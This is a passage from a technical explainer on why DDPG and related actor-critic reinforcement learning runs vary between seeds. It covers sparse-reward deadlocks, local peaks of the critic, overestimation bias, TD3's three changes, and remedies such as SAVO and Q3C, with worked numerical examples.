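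In the deadlock, DDPG's value estimates are stable and exactly right for the current policy, and the proof involves no approximation error. The "deadly triad", the other common explanation for such failures, therefore doesn't account for it. The triad is the combination of function approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping (targets that contain the algorithm's own estimates) and off-policy learning (data from a policy other than the one being evaluated). DDPG uses all three, and together they can make value estimates diverge. An algorithm such as DQN, which compares a short list of actions and takes the best, would not get stuck here because it would directly use the value of moving left.

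The separation is convincing for the deadlock but less convincing for how runs enter it. An exact critic that started at zero would stay at zero until the first reward, so the actor would have no gradient to follow. Approximation causes both the drift and the escape of most runs.

### Remedies

Matheron and colleagues replaced the actor's update in a version called DDPG-argmax. It draws 100 random actions and trains the actor to output the one with the highest critic value. Its success rate on 1D-TOY quickly reached 100 per cent. DDPG and DDPG-argmax differ only in how they train the actor, which is good evidence that DDPG's failures come from following the critic's local slope. Matheron and colleagues doubt that DDPG-argmax suits large action spaces. For a robot with six joints, 100 random actions cover the range about as densely as a grid with two settings per joint.

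They also suggest, without testing it, that the actor could move towards any stored action that turned out better than the critic expected. The stored action and its reward would then influence the actor, which DDPG's own update does not allow.

An actor that samples its actions from a distribution avoids the problem in another way. SAC, which has such an actor, solved 1D-TOY immediately. Perrin-Gilbert (2024) explains in *AFU* that where the critic is flat, SAC's training objective widens the distribution until some sampled actions reach a region where the critic slopes. SAC can still get stuck for other reasons. On a one-state task that Perrin-Gilbert also built, it settles on a poor action even though its critic is very accurate.

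Na and Lee's Soft DDPG keeps a deterministic actor but adds 50 random disturbances to its action and moves the actor towards those that the critic rates highly. This amounts to following the slope of a blurred critic. Blurring turns a step into a ramp, but the ramp is only as wide as the blur. Na and Lee used disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of an action range from −1 to 1. With the same proportion on 1D-TOY, the winning moves would lie five standard deviations from an actor stuck at 0.1. Only about one disturbance in 3.5 million would reach them, so the estimated slope would almost always be zero, even with an exact critic.

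Changes to the data and the critic's targets can help earlier in training. *ETGL-DDPG* (Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second replay buffer for episodes that reached the goal, and computes each target from the rewards collected up to the end of the episode. In a successful episode, the target then doesn't depend on what the current actor would do next, so a lucky sequence of moves raises the value of its early steps even if the actor would have gone the other way. Each change improved DDPG on its own in sparse-reward tasks, as did a more systematic method of exploration. The extra buffer alone should not free a run that is already in the deadlock, because the optimal data did not.

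A simpler precaution is to postpone training. Perrin-Gilbert ran 10,000 random steps before the first update in experiments with TD3, SAC and AFU. On 1D-TOY, half of all random first moves earn the reward, so the same delay would fill the buffer with rewards before the actor could drift, and the 1 per cent of runs that fail would probably succeed.

Random actions help little when the reward is far away. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2020), in *PBCS*, ran DDPG and TD3 in two-dimensional mazes where a point must get around walls to reach a target. Both algorithms failed in all but the simplest mazes, mainly because of poor exploration, a cause that the 1D-TOY experiment had deliberately excluded.

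The remaining option is to make the reward less sparse by rewarding progress. This gives the critic a nonzero gradient, but following it may lead to a poor policy. *PBCS* notes that such rewards create many local optima in mazes. For instance, a reward for getting closer to the target can keep the point stuck against a wall that stands in the way.

### Sparse rewards on larger bodies

To see whether the problem occurs beyond 1D-TOY, Matheron and colleagues made sparse-reward versions of two standard tasks. In Reacher, a simulated arm earned 1 point per step while its tip was within 0.06 of a fixed target. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner earned 2 points per step while its speed was above 2, for a maximum of 2,000 per episode. DDPG-argmax did better than DDPG on both tasks, even though HalfCheetah has six joints to control.

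They then let a good, previously trained actor control the cheetah in one episode out of every 20, so that the buffer always contained examples of fast running. DDPG improved a great deal but still did not solve the task, while DDPG-argmax did about as well as before. The paper concludes that the actor's update is DDPG's main weakness even here. But the improvement suggests that exploration was also part of the difficulty. Good data did not help the stuck runs on 1D-TOY, so most of the cheetah runs can't have been completely deadlocked. The theorem also does not strictly apply to HalfCheetah, because the rewards there do not end the episode and the actor collects some of them. The experiment used six seeds on HalfCheetah, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

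### Random dynamics and dense rewards

Random dynamics can remove the flatness. If a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 were added to every move on 1D-TOY, a move of 0.1 to the right from s = 0 would win 2.3 per cent of the time, and a slightly smaller move would win slightly more often. The immediate reward alone would then give the Q-value a slope of about −1.1 per unit of action where the actor is stuck, pushing the actor left. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the winning moves would be ten standard deviations away and the slope would be too small to matter. Randomness therefore helps only if it is wide enough to connect the actor's action with a better outcome. Soft DDPG's blur has the same limitation. These calculations assume an exact critic, and Matheron and colleagues tested only deterministic dynamics.

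The theorem's premise does not hold for dense rewards, which change a little with every change in the action. A walker that pushes slightly harder moves slightly faster and earns slightly more reward, so its Q-values generally have a nonzero slope with respect to the action.

Na and Lee compared DDPG on several tasks under the usual rewards and under stepped versions, which change in jumps, using five seeds each. On Pendulum, where a motor has to swing a pole upright, DDPG scored −150 with a standard deviation of 3 under the usual reward. Under the stepped reward it scored 1,798 with a standard deviation of 861, while Soft DDPG scored 2,182 ± 19. The two rewards use different scales, so only the spreads are worth comparing across rewards. Four runs at Soft DDPG's level and one near 260 would produce almost exactly DDPG's mean and standard deviation under the stepped reward. If that is what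 happened, each run either succeeded or failed, as on 1D-TOY, and the usual, smooth reward prevented this split.

DDPG runs also varied widely between seeds on two locomotion tasks with their usual dense rewards. The scores were 1,244 ± 567 on Hopper and 2,218 ± 1,037 on the two-legged walker, so the standard deviation was nearly half the mean on both. Because neither task has the sparse rewards that flatten the critic on 1D-TOY, these differences must have some other cause.

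## An actor stuck on a lower peak of its critic

With dense rewards, the critic has a slope at almost every action, so the deadlock of 1D-TOY does not arise. But the actor only climbs from the action it currently outputs, so it reaches a local maximum of the critic, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, and not necessarily the highest one. If the critic has several peaks in some state, a small difference between two runs' actors during training can lead them to different peaks, and so to very different actions.

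### Two peaks in one state

Take a task with one state and one action a between −1 and 1, and suppose the critic has already settled on this curve:

Q(a) = 2a² − 4a⁴ + 0.2a

The critic has a peak of about 0.35 near a = 0.52 and a lower peak of about 0.15 near a = −0.47. The trough between them is near a = −0.05.

The slope of the curve is 4a − 16a³ + 0.2. It is 0.041 at a = −0.04, so an actor there moves right, and −0.037 at a = −0.06, so an actor there moves left. The table shows both actors' actions when each update adds 0.05 times the slope to the action.

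| Updates | Actor that starts at −0.04 | Actor that starts at −0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 30 | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| 40 | 0.52 | −0.47 |

Near the trough, the slope is proportional to the distance from it, so the gap between the actors grows by about a fifth with each update. The actors start 0.02 apart and finish about 1 apart, which is half the action range. The second actor's action is worth less than half as much as the first's, and more training will not improve it.

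Exploration noise does not move the second actor off the lower peak, because the update still uses the critic's slope at the actor's own output, as on 1D-TOY. In a real run, the noise also limits what the critic can learn. Actions better than the lower peak begin at a = 0.24. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about seven standard deviations from an actor at −0.47, so the program would almost never try one of these better actions.

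Metz, Ibarz and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL*, ran DDPG on a single-step task with two action dimensions. The reward had a broad, low peak and a narrower, higher one, and DDPG converged to the lower peak. Stochastic policies can also get stuck. *Distributional Policy Optimization* (2019) constructs a one-state task with several reward peaks in which gradient updates can never move the policy into the interval that contains the best action.

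### Why a larger network does not help

Training a neural network is a non-convex problem in the weights, yet large networks usually train well. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the number of weights. A local maximum has to curve downward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a point with zero gradient would be a peak half the time in one dimension, one time in 64 in six dimensions, and practically never in 130,000. Real curvatures are not independent, but the more directions there are, the more likely it is that at least one leads up.

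DDPG's actor also has many weights, but they do not help it leave a peak of the critic. The gradient for every weight includes the critic's slope in the action as a factor, and that slope is zero at a peak. Any small change in the weights moves the action only slightly, and all the nearby actions have lower values. The number of action dimensions matters instead, which is six for the walker and one in the example.

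The example is simpler than real training, where the actor uses one network for all states and each update averages over a batch of them. A change that improves the action in most states can therefore push the action in another state across the trough between the critic's two peaks, towards either the better or the worse one.

Second, the critic changes during training. A peak can sink or merge with another while the actor is climbing it, so some runs escape and others are left on a peak that used to be the highest. A new DDPG actor outputs actions close to zero, which in the example is on the side of the higher peak, so nearly every run would succeed if the critic had its final shape from the start. But the critic's early slopes depend on its random initial weights, as they did on 1D-TOY, and the actor may have drifted a long way before the two peaks form.

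### Restricted pendulums and hoppers

To study critics with many peaks, Jain and colleagues made part of the action range of standard simulated bodies invalid, imitating worn or damaged hardware. Only actions inside certain spheres in the action range take effect, and the researchers adjusted these spheres so each task remained solvable. On Hopper, the simulator replaces an invalid action with zero torque for 0.008 seconds. On the inverted pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, it replaces an invalid force with a fixed push to the left for 0.02 seconds. Zero force would be a poor penalty there because it is often the best action when the pole is upright.

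The pendulum's action is a single number, so the critic's values in one state can be plotted as a curve. On the ordinary pendulum, this curve is smooth and has one peak. On the restricted pendulum, it has several peaks, and the plotted TD3 actor had stopped on one that was clearly lower than the highest.

Jain and colleagues computed the critic's values for 10,000 actions in Hopper and projected the three-dimensional action range onto a plane. The ordinary Hopper had one large region of high values with a clear path up to it, while the restricted version had several separate peaks. The projection distorts distances and the plotting method adds some roughness, so the number of peaks in these plots is not reliable. The plots also show a trained critic's estimates in selected states, so some peaks could be errors in those estimates rather than features of the task.

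Jain and colleagues define an actor's suboptimality in a state s as the gap between the critic's highest value there and its value at the actor's action:

suboptimality = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ(s))

For the actor stuck at −0.47 in the example, the suboptimality is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. It measures only the actor's part in a failure, so an actor that perfectly maximises a badly wrong critic has a suboptimality of zero.

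### Several actors and a flattened critic

The remedy that Jain and colleagues propose is SAVO (Successive Actors for Value Optimization), which they added to TD3. It works as follows.

1. The first actor proposes an action a₀ and trains on the critic in the usual way.
2. A *surrogate* of the critic raises every value below Q(s, a₀) to that level: Ψ(s, a) = max{Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀)}.
3. A second actor trains on this surrogate and proposes a₁.
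4. The next surrogate uses the higher of Q(s, a₀) and Q(s, a₁) as its floor, a third actor trains on it, and so on.
5. The program applies whichever proposal has the highest Q-value.

If the first actor in the example is stuck at −0.47, the surrogate is flat at 0.15 everywhere except between 0.24 and 0.70, so the lower peak is gone and only the hill with the better action remains. If the first actor is already on the higher peak, the surrogate is flat everywhere, and step 5 can still choose that actor's action.

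Raising the floor never adds a peak, provided that a peak must be strictly higher than the points around it. Any such peak of the surrogate must be above the floor, where the surrogate equals the critic, so it is also a peak of the critic. Since the floor never falls from one surrogate to the next, the number of peaks never rises.

However, the flat floor has the same drawback as the critic on 1D-TOY, because an actor outside the interval from 0.24 to 0.70 would receive no gradient. SAVO therefore trains a neural network to approximate each surrogate, which smooths the edge of the hill and can give the next actor a slope to follow. When Jain and colleagues used the exact surrogates instead, performance fell considerably on tasks with discrete actions. The proof about the number of peaks covers only the exact surrogates.

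When the action with the highest critic estimate is chosen from several actors' proposals, its estimate is at least as high as that of the first actor's action. But if all the actors end up on the same lower peak, the chosen action is on that peak too. The paper's main text says that the procedure converges to the optimal policy when the values are stored in a table, but its appendix proves only that it converges to some policy at which the critic's slope with respect to the action is zero.

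### What SAVO gained and cost

Jain and colleagues tested SAVO with three actors on seven tasks, using ten seeds per task. Four tasks used restricted bodies, and the other three had many discrete actions, such as choosing one of 10,000 items to recommend. Across the seven tasks, SAVO scored higher than ordinary TD3, TD3 with extra random actions drawn around the actor's output, and an ensemble of separate actors. It also learned faster than TD3 on three tasks with a simulated hand.

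In one test, researchers trained a SAVO agent with three actors until it performed well, then removed all but the first actor and kept the critic. The return dropped substantially. Because the critic had not changed, neither its errors nor poor exploration can explain the drop. The remaining actor failed to find actions that the critic already rated highly.

They also tried resetting TD3's networks during training on one of the discrete tasks, a maze full of mines. They reset either the whole network or its last layer every 200,000, 500,000 or one million iterations, and none of these versions beat TD3 without resets. A reset gives the actor a new starting point, but the actor can still end up on a poor peak again.

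Using more actors takes little extra memory but more time. In one comparison on a simulated body, a single actor had a return of 1,108 and took 0.062 seconds to choose its actions. The smaller of two SAVO versions had a return of 2,927 and took 0.088 seconds, and the larger had a return of 3,517 and took 0.122 seconds. Memory use rose from 619 to 681 megabytes. Doubling the time per decision may be acceptable in simulation but awkward on a robot that has to react quickly.

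### Other ways to search the critic

The *cross-entropy method* looks for the best action by drawing actions from a Gaussian distribution, computing the critic's value for each, fitting a new Gaussian to the best few, and repeating. *Q-Learning for Continuous Actions with Cross-Entropy Guided Policies* (2019) describes a policy that does this at every step, with the number of rounds, samples and selected actions as settings.

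In the two-peak example, 23 per cent of the range has a higher value than the lower peak, so ten actions drawn uniformly at random would all miss that part only about 7 per cent of the time. But if six joints each had to be in such an interval, about one random action in 7,000 would qualify. Later rounds can narrow the search only if earlier ones found something promising. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, SAVO did better than this method with only three proposals per decision.

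Searching at every step is also slow. *CAQL* (2019) suggests training a network to reproduce the results of the search, so that the controller can respond quickly after training. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) trains the actor with the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts the actor's distribution towards the best sampled actions in each state.

Another approach, used in *ACE* (2018), is to train several ordinary DDPG actors from independent random weights, in the hope that they will climb different peaks, and apply the proposed action with the highest Q-value. If the starting actions in the example were spread evenly over the range, 47 per cent of single actors would end on the lower peak, but all the actors in a group of three would do so only 11 per cent of the time. In practice, though, new DDPG actors all start with outputs near zero, so they may well climb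 the same peak.

An ensemble uses, within one run, the differences that would otherwise appear between runs. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes a team that trained several DDPG actors and critics separately, pooled the actors, and used the averaged critics to choose among the actions they proposed. Actors trained with different settings worked better together than actors saved at different stages of similar training.

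Changing the critic can also make its maximum easy to find. Metz and colleagues divided each action dimension into a list of settings and trained a network to choose a setting for one dimension at a time. With six joints and ten settings each, the program compares 60 values rather than a million combinations. On their two-peak task, this method found the better peak.

Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, dispensed with the actor altogether. Their algorithm, Q3C, learns a set of candidate actions aᵢ for each state, usually about 20, and a value Qᵢ for each. The value of any other action is a weighted average of these:

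Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / [ |a − aᵢ|² + c(Qₘₐₓ − Qᵢ) ]

The constant c controls the smoothing. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest input, and the formula reaches that value at the corresponding candidate. The critic's maximum is therefore always at the candidate with the highest Qᵢ, and the program can find it by comparing a short list, as DQN does. The critic's estimates can still be wrong.

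### From a poor peak to a spread between seeds

An actor can be stuck without adding to the run-to-run variance. If every actor in the example started at −0.06, every run would end with a value of 0.15, a loss of 0.20 with no spread. If half started on each side of the trough, the average would be 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The spread therefore can't be inferred from suboptimality without also knowing how often runs reach each peak.

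Jain and colleagues report averages over ten seeds but no figures for the spread between them. They also plot the share of runs that exceed each score, and at high scores this share is larger for SAVO than for the other methods. The plot pools all seven tasks, so it shows that poor results were rarer with SAVO but not how much the seeds differed on any one task.

Korkmaz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAVO, do report the spread between runs. They trained TD3 and Q3C with ten seeds on ordinary and restricted bodies. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, they made the valid regions smaller than the original program's default. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

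| Task | TD3 | Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 ± 888 | 3,206 ± 407 |
| Restricted Hopper | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 1,974 ± 1,170 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 ± 1,077 | 9,469 ± 949 |
| Restricted HalfCheetah | 2,277 ± 2,037 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |
| Restricted pendulum | 783 ± 349 | 1,000 ± 0 |

For TD3, restricting the actions increased the standard deviation from 29 to 83 per cent of the mean on Hopper, and from 11 to 89 per cent on HalfCheetah. One would expect this if runs ended on different peaks. But the restrictions also make good actions harder to find, so part of the increase may come from exploration.

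The clearest evidence that a better search can reduce the spread comes from the pendulum, where all the Q3C runs reached the maximum return of 1,000. TD3's mean and standard deviation are consistent with seven runs at 1,000 and three near 276, although other combinations are possible. On restricted HalfCheetah, Q3C's spread was about a quarter smaller than TD3's, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about that much. On restricted Hopper, Q3C had a higher average than TD3 and the same spread. The comparison also favours Q3C somewhat, because Korkmaz and colleagues chose its settings for the restricted tasks, while TD3 used settings tuned on the ordinary ones.

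The two groups got conflicting results with SAC, whose actor samples its actions from a distribution. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, TD3 beat SAC on restricted Hopper. In a timing test with five seeds, Korkmaz and colleagues found that SAC reached a return of about 2,000 on their version of the task and TD3 did not. Differences in the restrictions or programs may explain the conflict, but it is unclear whether random actions reliably help an actor past a lower peak.

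Actors show little sign of getting stuck in this way on the ordinary bodies. SAVO and most of the methods it was compared with did about equally well there, which fits the single broad peak in the plots of ordinary Hopper. Q3C's results varied less than half as much as TD3's on Hopper, but they varied more on the two-legged walker, with a standard deviation of 880 against TD3's 560. Lower peaks are therefore unlikely to be the main reason why runs differ on the standard tasks, at least for TD3. DDPG's actor follows its critic in the same way, but DDPG lacks TD3's protections against critic errors, so its critic may have false peaks even where the task has only one.

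## Critic errors, TD3 and the size of the critic

The critic has data on only a few actions in each state, so it overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others. These errors can create peaks in the estimated value that are absent from the true value. The actor's update moves towards actions with high estimates, whether or not those estimates are correct. Two runs start from different weights and collect different data, so their critics have errors in different places and their actors move towards different actions.

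### How overestimates arise and spread

Suppose five actions in some state are each worth exactly 100, and the critics of two runs give these estimates (the numbers are invented).

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 93 | 104 | 117 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 117 |
| Run B | 109 | 91 | 96 | 112 | 92 | 100 | 112 |

Both critics are right on average, but the action with the highest estimate is action 3 in run A and action 4 in run B, and both of those estimates are too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of five estimates averages about 112, and two runs have the same top action only one time in five. The highest of several noisy estimates usually includes a positive error, an effect called *overestimation bias*.

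The choice doesn't affect the return here because all five actions are equally good. With two actions worth 100 and 95, errors of the same size would make the worse one look better in 36 per cent of runs.

The overestimate also spreads to earlier states, because the target for the previous action includes γ times this estimate. Fujimoto and two colleagues described how such errors add up in the paper that introduced TD3: Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, write δ for the target minus the estimate and show that

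Q(s, a) = expected value of Σ γᵏ(rₖ − δₖ)

If every estimate is 1 point above its target, each δ is −1, and with γ = 0.99 the Q-value is 100 points too high.

DDPG updates its actor by gradient ascent on the critic's estimate rather than by choosing the highest-valued action from a list, so it is less obvious that overestimation bias affects it. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under some basic assumptions. They compare two copies of an actor. The first takes a small step in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate, as DDPG does, and the second takes an equally small step in the direction that most increases the true Q-value. The critic's estimate is then at least as high for the first copy as for the second, while the true value is at least as high for the second as for the first. So if the critic does not underestimate the second copy on average, it must either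 overestimate the first on average or be exactly right about it.

They also measured the bias while DDPG trained on Hopper and the two-legged walker. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

In another of their experiments on Hopper, they varied τ, the speed at which the target networks follow the trained ones, from 0.01 to 1. The critic's estimates converged to similar values at every speed when the policy was fixed. When the actor was also learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge.

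New data can correct an overestimate. As the actor moves towards the overvalued action, the program tries that action and stores a result worse than the critic predicted. But by then the updates that moved the actor have also changed its output in other states. An underestimate may last longer, because the actor moves away from the action and the program may not try it again.

### TD3's three changes

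TD3 trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, which start from different random weights. Both learn from the same target, which uses the smaller of their estimates:

y = r + γ min[ Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) ]

The actor follows the slope of Q₁ only. If the two rows of the table above came from the two critics of a single run, the actor would favour action 3, and the target would use 96 instead of 117. Over many such sets of errors, the smaller estimate of the favoured action averages about 99, close to the true 100.

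For an action that the actor has not singled out, the smaller of the two estimates is too low, averaging about 94. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this much less harmful, because the actor avoids underestimated actions and so does not carry the error into later targets. Taking the minimum also gives higher values to states where the critics are more accurate. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, the average would be 99. A consistent underestimate may still cause problems, and researchers have tried partly removing the minimum in agents that learn from camera images.

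These figures are for two critics whose errors are independent. In practice the critics share a replay buffer and a target, so both may overestimate the same action, and taking the minimum then removes only part of the error. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a method that had worked for DQN and takes less compute, which uses the current and target networks in place of two separate critics. Because the actor changes slowly, those networks were too similar, and the overestimates were about as large as DDPG's.

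TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates, so the critic can reduce its error before the actor learns from it. A longer delay would reduce the error further but leave the actor with too few updates.

Finally, TD3 adds noise to the action in the target:

a′ = μ′(s′) + ε

The noise ε is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, and TD3 limits it to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose the critic has a false bump 10 points high and 0.1 wide, centred on the actor's action. Without noise, the bump adds 10 points to the estimate in the target. With noise in one action dimension, a′ falls on the bump only a fifth of the time, so the bump adds about 2 points on average. Soft DDPG applies similar smoothing in the actor's update instead of the critic's target.

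### What each change added

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two versions of DDPG for one million steps each, with ten seeds per version. One was the OpenAI Baselines program, and the other was their own re-tuned DDPG, which had TD3's networks and settings but none of its three changes. Among other differences, the re-tuned version used a higher learning rate for the actor, target networks that updated faster and no penalty on the critic's weights. The table gives the average return over the last ten evaluations.

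| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG, re-tuned | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Re-tuned + smaller of two critics | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Re-tuned + delayed actor | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Re-tuned + target noise | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
| TD3 (all three) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
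| TD3 without smaller of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed actor | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

The second critic matters most. Removing it reduced the return by 44 per cent on Hopper and the walker and by 80 per cent on Ant, a four-legged body. On Ant, adding it to the re-tuned DDPG achieved nearly all of TD3's gain. On Hopper, adding any single change made little difference, but removing any one of the three from TD3 lowered the return by about 900 points or more.

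On HalfCheetah, by contrast, re-tuning alone raised the average by more than 5,000 points, whereas the three changes together added about 1,100. TD3 did no worse there without the second critic, so overestimation was probably not what limited DDPG's score.

The ablation results include no measure of spread, so the smaller differences are uncertain. If single DDPG runs on Hopper have a standard deviation of about 1,000, as in earlier experiments, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 450. The delayed actor's gain of 403 points over the re-tuned DDPG could then easily be due to chance.

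### Whether the spread fell

TD3 clearly raised the average return on most tasks. It is harder to tell whether it also reduced run-to-run variance, because the main comparison in the 2018 paper gives a standard deviation for TD3 but not for DDPG.

*Tianshou* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a reinforcement learning library with benchmark results that include the spread of DDPG returns across seeds. Tianshou's *Benchmark* uses ten seeds and, like the main TD3 comparison, reports the highest average return within one million steps. The table below compares Tianshou's DDPG results with the TD3 results of Fujimoto and colleagues, and treats the figure after each ± as a standard deviation in both.

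| Task | TD3 | Relative spread | DDPG | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 ± 859 | 9% | 11,719 ± 466 | 4% |
| Hopper | 3,564 ± 115 | 3% | 2,197 ± 972 | 44% |
| Walker | 4,683 ± 540 | 12% | 1,401 ± 905 | 65% |
| Ant | 4,372 ± 1,000 | 23% | 990 ± 4 | 0.4% |

The comparison is rough because the programs differ in more than the algorithm. It suggests that TD3 varied much less than this DDPG on Hopper and the walker, but not on HalfCheetah, where this DDPG also had the higher average.

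On Ant, DDPG's runs scored almost the same because they all did badly. Ant gives about 1,000 points for staying upright without moving, so the runs probably all learned to do that. TD3's scores vary more because its runs learned to walk, some better than others.

The walker result is fairly secure. Korkmaz and colleagues found a standard deviation of 560 for TD3, close to the 540 here, and Na and Lee found 1,037 for DDPG. But on Hopper, Korkmaz and colleagues measured 3,113 ± 888 for TD3. That spread is still smaller than DDPG's as a share of the mean, but almost as large in points. The 2018 figure of 115 may be unusually low, partly because it comes from the best moment in training.

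A high typical score does not guarantee consistent runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained five algorithms, including DDPG, TD3 and SAC, 30 times on each of several simulated bodies. They measured the spread between runs by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, and ranked the algorithms on each task. During training, TD3 and SAC had similar median returns, but SAC ranked better on every reliability measure, including the spread between runs.

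### A larger critic

If critic errors cause part of the spread, a more accurate critic should reduce it. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task based on a water treatment plant. At each step, the program chooses three settings for a conventional controller, which then runs a pump for 55 simulated seconds. The reward depends on how closely the water flow matches its target. The task has no changing state and no later rewards to predict, so the critic only has to learn the immediate reward for each choice of settings.

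They trained a basic actor-critic algorithm with two sizes of critic, two layers of 64 units and two layers of 256. They used ten seeds at each of seven learning rates, with three types of random policy. The relative spread was consistently lower with the larger critic. Their program kept training the critic until its average squared error on a batch fell below 0.001, or for at most 100 updates per step, which gave the larger network a chance to use its extra capacity.

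A second experiment also points to the critic. The actor's update used a mixture of the actual reward R and the critic's estimate q:

λR + (1 − λ)q

With λ = 0, the actor relied entirely on the critic and results varied greatly between runs. Raising λ to 0.3 reduced the variation considerably and recovered most of the lost performance. The best value was λ = 0.9.

A third experiment used SAC with ten actor updates and one critic update per step. With a Gaussian policy, the relative spread was about 11 times as large as when the critic trained until its error was small. This supports the reasoning behind TD3's delayed actor updates, although TD3's ratio of two critic updates to one actor update is much less extreme.

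The evidence on critic size does not transfer directly to DDPG. The basic actor-critic algorithm uses the critic's values to make actions with high estimates more likely, while DDPG uses the critic's slope to adjust the actor's action. A critic can predict values accurately and still have a slope in the wrong direction at that action. DDPG's targets also contain the critic's own estimates, so a larger network may fit the errors in those targets more closely. In Henderson and colleagues' DDPG runs on Hopper, the critic's size had little effect on the average return.

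Shah and colleagues ran DDPG on the pump task, but only with the smaller critic. DDPG was less stable than the other algorithms, and few combinations of noise settings gave both a high average and a low spread. The cause may have been the shape of the reward function rather than critic error. Most of the action range is a plateau of low rewards with a narrow region of good settings, so some DDPG actors may have been stuck on the plateau, as on 1D-TOY.

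### How much of the variation comes from the seed

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, measured how much variation comes from the seed compared with other sources. They studied SAC and six variants that differ in how the critic learns, as well as PPO and PQN, a relative of DQN without a replay buffer. They did not study DDPG or TD3.

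The study comprised about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, seven of them with continuous actions. For each algorithm and task, the researchers drew about 64 random combinations of settings, trained three to five seeds on each, and scored every trained policy over 50 episodes. They then divided the total variation in scores into four parts:

total = between tasks + between settings + between seeds + between episodes

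The part for seeds, for example, is the sum of the squared differences between each run's average and the average of all runs with the same settings on the same task.

On the continuous tasks, differences between tasks accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in SAC and the other methods with one-step targets, and settings, seeds and episodes accounted for the rest. Tasks accounted for only 24 to 45 per cent in the variants whose targets use rewards from many steps. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of settings naturally mattered less, and seeds and episodes accounted for more of the variation.

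Seeds can account for a small share of the variance in scores and still make them differ widely between runs. Suppose scores run roughly from 0 to 1 with an overall standard deviation of 0.4, and seeds account for a tenth of the variance. The standard deviation between seeds is then about 0.13, enough to change which of two similar algorithms scores higher.

The calculation also understates the effect of the seed. The average for each combination of settings depends partly on which seeds were used, so some of the variance between seeds is counted as variance between settings. This share is a third with three seeds and a fifth with five. Kleuker and colleagues also note that a method that fails in every run shows little variance between seeds, which seems to have happened with DDPG on Ant.

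Their best variant on continuous tasks trained the critic on stretches of at least 32 stored steps, so its targets relied more on actual rewards and less on the critic's estimates. It had more random settings that worked well than SAC did. This would make sense if target errors were a problem, but the variant also used larger batches and a different update schedule, and giving still more weight to long stretches did not help.

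SAC and DDPG both use one-step targets, but SAC has a stochastic policy and, on these continuous tasks, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to DDPG, although the same method would work for it.

### What a perfect critic would leave

If DDPG's critic always gave the exact Q-values of the current policy, it would not overestimate them, and its random initial weights would no longer matter. Exploration noise and batch sampling would matter less, because they would affect only which states the actor's update averages over.

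Removing the critic does not test this, because even an imperfect critic helps by averaging over many noisy rewards. When Shah and colleagues set λ to 1, so that the actor learned only from actual rewards, runs with a Gaussian policy still varied greatly at their default learning rate. Runs with λ = 0.9 stayed close together.

Even with a perfect critic, the actors would start from different random weights, so they could climb different peaks where the true Q-values have several. They could also settle into different gaits that earn the same return.

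Even with an accurate critic, a run could get stuck standing still. For a hopper that has learned only to balance, a small push forward may have a low Q-value because its current policy would fail to catch the fall. That low value would be correct, so the actor's updates would not move it toward hopping. Another run that happened to start hopping earlier could reach a much higher return.

On 1D-TOY, a critic with exact Q-values would make the results worse, because every run whose actor heads right would stay stuck. Most of these runs escape only because the neural network smooths the jump in value.

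## Walking from camera images: runs that never start to learn

In the experiments so far, the controller received the body's angles and velocities as numbers. It can also learn from camera images, using a convolutional network, the *encoder*, to turn the pixels into a list of features that the actor and critic use in place of the state. DrQ-v2, released in 2021, is DDPG with such an encoder, two critics as in TD3, and slightly shifted copies of the images as extra training data.

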